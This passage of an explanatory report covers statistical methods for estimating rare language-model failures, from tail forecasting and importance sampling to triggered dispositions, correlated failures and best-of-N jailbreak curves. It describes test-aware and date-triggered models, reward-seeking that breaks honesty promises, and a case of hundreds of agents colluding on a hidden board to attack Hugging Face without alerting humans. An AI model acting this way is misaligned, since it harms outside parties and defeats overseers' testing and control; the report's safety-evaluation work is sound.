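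The forecast starts by converting each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p(*x*)), which rises with p(*x*) and spreads out the very small values. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above a level ψ, the method assumes that at the high end

ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*

for some constants *a* and *b*. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend it to the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed.

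For example, suppose that 1 test prompt in 100 has a p(*x*) of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts are ten times rarer. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase in rarity also shrinks it by a third. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a p(*x*) of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%, although no test prompt had a p(*x*) near either figure.

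The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the highest values in samples approach one of three standard shapes, much as averages approach a bell curve. Jones and colleagues assume one of these shapes, the Gumbel distribution, and call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. They justify the choice partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, so the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts work.

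They tested it on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each kind, and they used at most 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

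The forecasts were off by an average of about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of nearly 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the others must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A developer who needs to know whether a risk is below a strict limit could not rely on a single such forecast.

Most of these results concern the probability that the model writes one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling. This probability understates the risk because the model can give away the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The worst-query forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5, but the team excluded the kinds of request for which one of the first 100 prompts already succeeded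 more than half the time.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for their generated rewordings of harmful requests. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the chance that the worst prompt among the rest would exceed a given risk, and the predictions were close. This is an easier test because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

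Developers might also train a model to make its failures easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models so that a forecast from a few tasks matches the worst result over many. Ordinary safety training may lower every risk score by the same factor. That would leave the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast that was too low before training may still be too low afterward.

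### Making rare failures common

In Jones and colleagues' work, p(*x*) can take a range of values because outputs are sampled randomly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead study greedy decoding, where all the randomness is in the inputs. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a model rank a chosen token first, and use this harmless event as a stand-in for a rare failure.

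Importance sampling methods draw prompts from an altered distribution in which the failure is common, then correct for the alteration. If prompt *x* has probability *q*(*x*) in the real distribution and *g*(*x*) in the altered one, each failure on *x* counts as *q*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) of a failure. The average of these weighted counts over all sampled prompts is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, as long as the altered distribution includes every prompt on which the model can fail.

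Suppose a model fails only when three particular tokens fill the first three positions of a prompt, and each independently appears in its position 1% of the time. The failure rate is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tester raises each token's share to 50%, one prompt in eight will fail. The tester corrects for this by counting each failure as (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, of a failure, and an eighth of this is again one in a million. A thousand altered prompts estimate the rate to within about 8%, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 140 million prompts for the same precision.

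The tester has to find those three tokens first. Wu and Hilton use gradients, which estimate how a small change at each position would affect the chosen token's score. Their simpler method adjusts each position separately. Their other method takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. It worked better on the largest of their models, probably because such combinations matter more in that model.

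If the search misses some ways to fail, the estimate will usually be too low. Suppose the model above also fails on a second, equally common set of three tokens in the same positions, so the true rate is two in a million. Raising each token in the first set to 50% makes the second set rarer, at about one altered prompt in 8 million. Nearly every test of a thousand prompts would give an estimate of one in a million and look precise. The method is still right on average, but only because about one test in 8,000 would include the second set and give an estimate of nearly 1%.

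Later work applies importance sampling to outputs to estimate p(*x*) for a single prompt. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, by adding a vector to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

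For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's p(*x*) at five in a trillion. The direct runs used to check the method numbered only 10,000 per request, too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The estimate therefore depends on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

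Long answers make the weighting unstable because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two versions of the model differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token answer changes by a factor of about 21,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's parameters instead of its activations. They also add a penalty that stops the altered model from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail.

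They tested this method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness shown in the three-token example, that stable weights among the failures the altered model finds don't prove it has found them all.

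*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes another unbiased method for a single prompt and tests it on small and large modern models. Testers can reuse the method's samples if they change the definition of the rare event. This helps when the measured rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions, as it does for harmful answers.

### Estimating without finding a failure

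Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need to find a failing prompt. In the main one, they ran the model on *n* random prompts and recorded the activations just before the model computes its final scores. They split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the chosen token and one containing everything else. They then combined every first part with every second part, which gave *n*² artificial sets of activations, and counted how many would give the chosen token the highest score.

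An engineer could estimate in the same way how often the sea will overtop a wall. Pairing every day's tide with every day's storm surge turns 1,000 days of records into a million combinations, some worse than any day on record. The estimate is good only if tides and surges are independent. If surges tend to come with high tides, it will be too low.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Python code or English words. The target events had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They established these probabilities with about 4.3 billion direct runs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Both forms of importance sampling beat the activation method, which beat direct sampling.

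They still see promise in the activation method because some searches are infeasible. Their example is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. They consider an input that gives a chosen output too hard to find in practice, but estimating the chance that a random input will do so is easy if you treat the outputs as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of likelier steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before.

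This method starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close the chosen token is to ranking first. It discards the low scorers, copies the rest, varies the copies at random, and repeats this with a higher threshold until the token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold. The random variation follows a curve fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that curve fits far from the data. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any text.

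The best estimator depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failing prompt and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one event to another. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method did best.

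A regulator who fears a catastrophe might choose the estimator that tends to overestimate, while a company deciding which possible failures to investigate first might prefer the less biased one.

These experiments cover probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ in models with one to four layers. The prompts are strings of independent random tokens, unlike real user prompts. The reference values are uncertain at the bottom of the range because 4.3 billion runs contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on harmful behaviour.

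### A failure with no near misses

Most of these methods treat a rare failure as the far end of a smooth range, with milder or more likely cases leading up to it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that this assumption is unjustified for software. An engineer can build a bridge to carry more than its expected load because strain increases with load. But software fails on particular combinations of events, which need not resemble one another or be extreme in any way.

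Suppose a language model always fails when a prompt contains one exact reference code, which a customer's software adds to 1 request in 10 million. A billion requests will include about 100 of these failures.

A second model might handle the code correctly but behave identically to this one on every other prompt. A test set of 1,000 prompts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the code. If the code is absent, the two models have the same p(*x*) on every test prompt and therefore the same ten highest scores, so the Gumbel-tail method gives the same forecast for both. Fitting a better curve would not distinguish them, because the data are the same.

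The other methods do no better unless something guides them to the string. A gradient-based search might find it if prompts with part of the code moved the model slightly towards failure, but if only an exact match has any effect, the search has no gradient to follow. The activation methods would extrapolate from activations on prompts without the code.

The 3/*n* bound still holds in this example. After a thousand prompts without a failure, it limits each twin's failure rate to 0.3%, which is correct for both. The bound is less precise than a forecast because, unlike a forecast, it requires no assumption about the shape of the range. Like any statement about a deployment rate, the bound holds only while the mix of requests stays the same.

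The probability of some language model failures varies gradually across prompts. When Jones and colleagues estimated p(*x*) by repeated sampling, the highest values lay close to the expected line for many kinds of request, though not all. But the prompts for each kind of request were variations on one question, and such prompts are the most likely to produce a smooth range of values. These results do not rule out a fixed disposition with a single narrow trigger, because such a disposition would not change the line.

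### When to withhold an estimate

The methods rely on different assumptions about the inputs, and a developer should publish an estimate only if there is some reason to believe the assumptions behind it.

| Method | Assumption about inputs | When to withhold the number |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Test prompts are independent draws from the mix in use | Testers chose the prompts by hand, or use has since changed |
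| Gumbel-tail forecast | Testing and use share one mix, and the riskiest prompts follow a smooth curve | Attackers adapt to the model, or a narrow trigger is plausible |
| Importance sampling over inputs | The tester can calculate how likely each prompt is | The search finds no failures, or different searches disagree |
| Importance sampling over outputs | None, because the prompt is fixed | Someone wants a deployment rate but has no representative prompts |
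| Recombined activations | Sampled prompts reveal how activations vary, and the two parts are independent | The two parts vary together, or a trigger may be missing from the sample |
| Splitting into likelier steps | A curve fitted to sampled activations holds far beyond them | The curve fits the highest sampled values badly |

A developer can check some of these conditions with little extra work. With 1,000 test prompts, for instance, it can fit the Gumbel line to 100 of them and see whether the line predicts the riskiest of the other 900. If the prediction is far off, the developer has good reason to withhold the forecast. A close match supports extending the line by a similar factor, to about 10,000 prompts, but is much weaker evidence for extending it to a billion.

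If the developer must withhold a forecast because a narrow trigger is plausible, it can still report the zero-failure bound. After a million representative conversations without a failure, it could accurately say that the failure rate is probably at most 3 in a million as long as use stays the same. A regulator whose limit is one in a billion would then know that the test had not shown compliance.

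## Fixed learned dispositions and failures shared by every copy

Training can produce a model that always misbehaves under one condition and is otherwise harmless, like the imaginary model that always failed on one exact reference code. On any prompt, such a model fails either every time or never, so random sampling plays no part in its failures. Whether it has a failure rate depends on how often its trigger appears.

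### Four models with different triggers

Imagine four models that misbehave whenever their condition holds and never otherwise.

The dice model fails when its prompt contains a die roll of six. If board game players send it their rolls of fair dice, it fails on one prompt in six on average. This rate is as dependable as any produced by sampling, but the randomness comes from the die. The same model would fail at a different rate for a player with a loaded die.

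The topic model misbehaves when a user mentions a certain election. That might happen in 1 conversation in 2,000 for most of the year and 1 in 50 during the week of the vote. Both are ordinary frequencies of the kind Littlewood described. An operator can estimate them from its records, as long as it remembers that they change with the news.

The test-aware model misbehaves when it believes that nobody is testing it. Its failure rate in real use is therefore the share of real conversations that it believes are real. Tests give a biased estimate of this rate. A model that told tests from real use as well as GPT-5.2 did would misbehave in about 1% of tests and 95% of real conversations, and running more tests would only measure the 1% more precisely. The operator could estimate the true rate by checking a random sample of real conversations, but only after releasing the model.

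The calendar model misbehaves from 1 January 2028 onwards. Its failure rate is zero in 2027 and 100% in 2028, and any average across the two years depends on how much of each is included. Daniels and Tudor's program that mishandled 29 February failed once every four years, but the calendar model's condition begins only once, and for all copies at the same moment, so there is no series of trials in which to count how often it occurs. Running a million copies throughout 2027 would not reveal the flaw. A tester might expose it in one run by putting a date after 2027 in the prompt, but the chance that someone will think of this is not a failure rate of the model.

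In all four cases the disposition supplies only part of the failure rate. If a model fails only when its trigger is present, then

failure rate = P(trigger) × P(failure | trigger)

The second factor, the strength of the disposition, is 1 for all four models. It depends on the model and its decoding settings, and a tester who can produce the trigger can measure it. The first factor depends on how people use the model, and it has no stable value for the calendar model.

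### Producing the trigger on purpose

Real dispositions are seldom as strict as these. Researchers have measured reward-seeking, for example, which is a tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty, so counting bad answers in ordinary tests may not distinguish them.

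In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what two copies of a model believed about their grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

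The team did this with two checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, which suggests that it had been acting as if the grader mainly rewarded finishing the task.

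Because of random sampling, the same checkpoint with the same belief sometimes kept the promise and sometimes broke it. The 87% is therefore a real frequency, but it measures the strength of a disposition, not how often the model would fail in deployment. To estimate the deployment rate, a developer would also need to know how often a model in use holds this belief and faces such a choice. If that happens in 1 task in 1,000, the disposition produces a failure in about 0.09% of tasks, and if it happens in 1 task in 10, in 8.7%. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs, because a model might think about graders when it writes code and ignore them in conversation.

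To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The researchers changed beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. This makes the method one of the few ways to study models like the test-aware one before release.

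### Separating the model from the mix of tests

A different approach is to estimate the disposition itself from many tasks that call for different amounts of it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent a propensity, such as caution about risk, as a number θ that belongs to the model. Each task has an ideal band from *l* to *u*, because too much caution can be as harmful as too little. Leaving out some adjustments for narrow bands, the probability of success is

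*A* σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* controls how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and *A* scales the peak to 1. A model in the middle of the band nearly always succeeds, and one at either edge succeeds about half the time.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers red things to blue ones and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes the model choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference leads to the wrong choice. Suppose a slightly biased model always fails the first task and always passes the second. A test with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would give a 90% failure rate, and a test with the opposite mix would give 10%. The model's θ is the same in both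 tests, which is why they object to summing up a propensity in a single score.

Researchers measured four propensities in six families of models pushed towards one extreme or the other. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, which is good evidence that a model can carry a measurable tendency from one test to another. But the tasks were deliberately easy multiple-choice questions, and the formula assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as a task's demands change. Until the end of 2027, the calendar model would get the same estimated propensity, θ, as a harmless twin.

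### Dispositions that training changes by accident

A developer who measures one disposition carefully may still miss others that the same training produced. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time in three open models, then measured all 24 again to see how strengthening one affected the others. They strengthened the traits using instructions in the prompt, examples in the prompt, training on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning.

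The other traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one. Some side effects were unwelcome. Training models on examples of cooperation made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training them to claim sentience often made them more power-seeking.

The side effects were partly predictable. For training on example answers, the best predictor was the result of the same training on the other two models. Its rank correlation was 0.71, so it accounted for about half of the variation in how the side effects ranked. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the design of the experiment but not its results, and its forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation is still hard to predict.

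A developer therefore cannot safely infer an untested disposition from tested ones. A tester can produce a trigger and measure the strength of the response only after suspecting that the trigger matters. Hunter and colleagues measured traits they had chosen in advance, with at least 100 test questions each, so they too could have missed a side effect that appeared only under some unusual condition.

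### A weaker disposition or a narrower trigger

When developers find misbehaviour, they usually train against it and measure again. A lower rate can mean that the model's inclination to misbehave has weakened in every situation, or that it is as strong as before but limited to fewer situations, particularly ones that don't look like tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks that give it an opportunity, and further training cuts this to 0.5% on the developer's tests. If the training weakened the disposition everywhere, the rate on such tasks in real use will also be about 0.5%. But the model may instead have learned to behave well whenever it classifies a task as a test, while still misbehaving on 10% of the other tasks. If it correctly classifies 95% of tests, it will misbehave on 10% of the remaining 5%, which also gives a measured rate of 0.5%. If it misclassifies 5% of real tasks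 as tests, its rate in real use will be 9.5%, nineteen times the measured rate.

The developer could distinguish these possibilities by sorting the test results according to whether the model recognised the test. In 10,000 tests, each model would fail about 50 times. The weakened model's failures would be spread over all the tests, with two or three among the 500 it did not recognise. The other model's failures would all be among those 500. But it is hard to know which tests a model recognised, because models often mention graders or tests in their written reasoning, but not always. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of attention to graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

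Some evidence suggests that training could narrow the trigger. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues studied training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Højmark and colleagues report, on evidence they call preliminary, that this training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. We would expect this if the model had partly learned when good behaviour is rewarded. The finding does not establish how much of any particular reduction is genuine, and training could both weaken the disposition and narrow its trigger.

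A reduction from 10% to 0.5% is therefore evidence of improvement in situations like the tests. To claim the same reduction elsewhere, a developer needs evidence from situations that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or from experiments that directly change the model's beliefs.

### Rates across training runs

A developer could measure how often training produces a calendar model, even though nobody can count how often the model's date arrives. The developer could train a model 100 times, each time with a different random starting point and a different random data order, and count how many of the results had the flaw. If 10 did, the flaw would have an ordinary frequency of 10% across training runs.

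The 10% rate would describe the procedure, while the one model that the developer releases either has the flaw or does not. Someone who knew only the rate could reasonably be 10% confident that the released model was flawed. Testing could lower that figure. If 10 of 100 models are flawed and the developer discards the 9 that tests catch, 1 of the remaining 91 is flawed, or about 1.1%. If tests cannot reveal the flaw, as with the test-aware model, all 100 pass and the figure stays at 10%.

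How much the results would vary from run to run depends on how training spreads a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If training favours answers only according to their reward, a simple form of the equation gives the change in how common a trait is as

change = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

where *w* is the reward for an answer, *z* is 1 if the answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more.

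For example, suppose that 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattering answers receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.5. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so one round of training raises the share of flattering answers by 0.009 / 0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%. After 20 such rounds the share would reach 81%, even though nobody intended to reward flattery. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a simple simulated system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones, although the reward depended only on the quality of the action.

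A trait with a steady advantage of this kind should spread in nearly every training run. Luck matters more for a trait that is very rare at first, because training can only reward a trait that appears in the sampled answers. If a trait appears in one answer in a million and training draws 100,000 answers, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears at all, so the same procedure could produce different models in different runs.

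Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. The framework is meant to help developers remove the causes of unwanted traits, which is close to Leveson's advice to fix a flaw instead of measuring it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler mathematical model and similarly concludes that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare to begin with.

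Nobody has the data to estimate a rate across training runs for the largest models, because each run is too expensive to repeat many times. Højmark and colleagues compared two stages of one o3 run, so their result cannot show whether a second run would have gone the same way. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried their method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that such training does not automatically produce reward-seeking. But Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this test does not repeat the o3 run. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

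Even a well-measured failure rate across training runs would mean something different for a model than for a valve. If 1.1% of a factory's valves are faulty and 10,000 customers buy one each, about 110 of them will get a faulty valve. If a model has a 1.1% chance of being flawed and 10,000 customers use it, there is a 1.1% chance that all of them are using a flawed model and a 98.9% chance that none of them are.

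### Failures with a common cause

Leveson objects to risk assessments that multiply probabilities as if failures were independent. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant had several layers of protection, including refrigeration, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. An analyst who assumed that each was unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, would expect all three to be unavailable one time in a million. On the night of the leak, none of them did its job. The plant was losing money, and the same cost-cutting by its managers had weakened all the protections.

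Leveson makes the same point about the *Titanic*. The ship was going too fast, its crew kept a poor watch, and it carried too few lifeboats. Confidence that the ship could not sink probably contributed to all three, even though they look like a run of bad luck.

Copies of a language model have more in common than the parts of a chemical plant, because they share every weight. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies and gives each copy one task a day. In one case, each copy fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the other, a condition that makes every copy fail occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and no copy fails on other days.

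| | Independent failures | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of any failure on a given day | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of the daily number | About 3 | About 316 |
| Chance that two given copies both fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two cases call for different precautions, even though the deployment rate is 0.1% in both. If failures are independent, the operator can plan for about ten incidents a day and learn from them. If failures depend on a shared condition, the operator will most likely see none for a year or more, and then every copy will fail at once. Having one copy check another's work makes undetected failures a thousand times rarer when failures are independent, but it doesn't help when they are shared, because the checker fails whenever the worker does.

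The shared condition also makes a clean record misleading. After 30 days without a failure, the operator has 300,000 good answers but only 30 independent trials of the condition, so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 10, not 1 in 100,000. The operator had a 97% chance of getting through those 30 days without a failure.

Most real systems lie between fully independent and fully shared failures, and even a small shared part matters. Suppose each copy fails 0.1% of the time, with 1% of its failures coming from a shared condition and the other 99% independent. Two given copies will then fail together about 11 times in a million. That is eleven times the rate expected under full independence, even though a single copy's failures would look almost entirely random.

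Random sampling can make copies behave differently when they meet the same condition. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models copies that all follow one policy and face the same situation at the same time but may act differently. Suppose the condition occurs on 2 days in 1,000, and each copy then has a 50% chance of failing. The average is still ten failures a day, but two given copies fail together on 1 day in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. That is still 500 times the rate expected if the copies failed independently.

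An operator can get more protection by using a checker with different weights, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but models with different weights do not necessarily fail independently. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, the same training changed different models in similar ways, although two of the three models were closely related. To learn how much a second model helps, the operator has to measure how often both models fail on the same task, because this cannot be calculated from their separate failure rates.

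### Seven hundred agents in one attack

A case from July 2026 shows that agents' behaviour can be far from independent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, to test their hacking skills. It gave investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

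Since OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 3.5% of them took part in the attack. This figure is almost useless as a failure rate for one agent, because over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 3.5%, the chance that ten given agents would all join would have been about 3 in a quadrillion, compared with about 35% if the probability had been 90%.

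Common causes partly explain the agents' behavior. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were working on the same collection of tasks, and the designers estimate that 30% to 40% of these were impossible by the permitted method. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Most of the agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour were trying to learn how the test was scored.

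The agents also influenced one another, which the example of 10,000 copies leaves out. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task but continued because the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it". Testing one agent at a time could not have measured an agent's chance of misbehaving, because that chance depended on what other agents had already done.

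Agents repeatedly set up message boards, which suggests a stable disposition that appeared whenever the conditions were right, rather than one unlucky random draw. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day. On 8 July agents set up a new one, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of it, started the board that became the main one. The attack on an outside company is harder to generalise from, because METR examined only one such attack.

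The agents were also poor checks on one another. METR's search of the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. If each of the 1,200 agents had even an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the probability that none would do so would be about 6 in a million. A shared disposition not to report explains this much better. A few agents showed restraint, including one that decided not to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

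The investigation had a similar weakness. The records were too long for people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. They checked what they could by hand, but could not rule out that the model had misled them. Having more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol review the records would have done little to remove a bias that all the copies shared.

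## Failures that someone sets out to produce

A deployment rate describes failures that people run into while using a model for something else. Other failures happen because someone tries to produce them. An attacker searches for wording that gets round a model's training, a researcher builds a situation in which a model might misbehave, and a tester checks whether a model can do something dangerous. This deliberate effort to find inputs or methods that bring out a behaviour or capability is called elicitation.

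Elicitation changes only *q*(*x*), how often each prompt occurs, and leaves *p*(*x*), the probability that the prompt leads to a failure, the same. The searcher determines *q*(*x*) by keeping the prompts that produce failures and dropping the rest.

Suppose a tester tries 5,000 prompts, finds one on which the model fails half the time, and runs it 1,000 times. The tester will count about 500 failures, which gives a good estimate of p(*x*) for that prompt but almost no evidence about how often users encounter the failure.

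### Trying again until it works

Random sampling helps an attacker, who can send the same prompt again and hope for a different answer. If each try independently produces a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that *k* tries all fail to produce one is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent try has a 0.001 probability of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. A model that looks safe to a user who asks once is therefore unsafe against an attacker who can automate the requests. Under greedy decoding without batch effects, repeating a prompt gives the same output, so the attacker would have to change the prompt.

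An attacker's chance of success is thus a curve that rises with effort, whether effort is measured in tries, money or hours of skilled work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured expert effort and found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, although its testers found weaknesses in every system they tried. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* described a similar improvement, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Reporting only a 100% success rate for both models would have hidden these differences in effort.

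The curve also depends on what the attacker needs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every try works, which suits an attacker who wants a dependable method. If each try has a 0.9 probability of success, at least one success in ten tries is practically certain, but the probability that all ten succeed is only 35%. More tries raise the first probability and lower the second.

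### Why success slows down

Tests of resistance to attack usually cover many requests, and p differs among them. For any single request, the chance that every try has failed shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. Earlier researchers had found that the average of this chance over a whole collection of requests shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in tries divides the share of requests on which every try has failed by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the slower decline by the differences in p.

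This happens because the easy requests succeed first. After a thousand tries, most of the remaining requests have a p, or chance of success per try, below about 1 in 1,000, so further tries rarely succeed. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *k* tries is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(*k* + 1). That leaves 10% of requests after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every request had a p of 0.5 instead, only 0.2% would remain after 9 tries and practically none after 99.

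More generally, if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(*b* − 1), the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *k* attempts eventually falls as *k*^(−*b*). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse. When *b* is small, many requests have a very low p, so the share falls slowly.

In a test of this account on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, success on each problem or request followed its own exponential curve, as the formula predicts. Llama 3 8B had been an exception to the power law in the earlier work, with its average success rate for harmful requests rising faster. Every request had succeeded against it within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of requests with very low success rates to slow the rise in the average.

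In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks of this kind succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attack had had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, the success rate would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Using the simple formula with the one-attempt rate would therefore have greatly overestimated the danger at a hundred attempts.

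The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Suppose a tester tries each request 100 times and treats those that never succeed as having a p of zero. A request with a p of 0.002 has an 82% chance of passing this test, and an 86% chance of giving way within 1,000 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid the error by fitting a curve, the Beta distribution, to the spread of p across requests. They then predict success after *N* tries from the observed success after *n*:

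success(*N*) = 1 − [1 − success(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)^α

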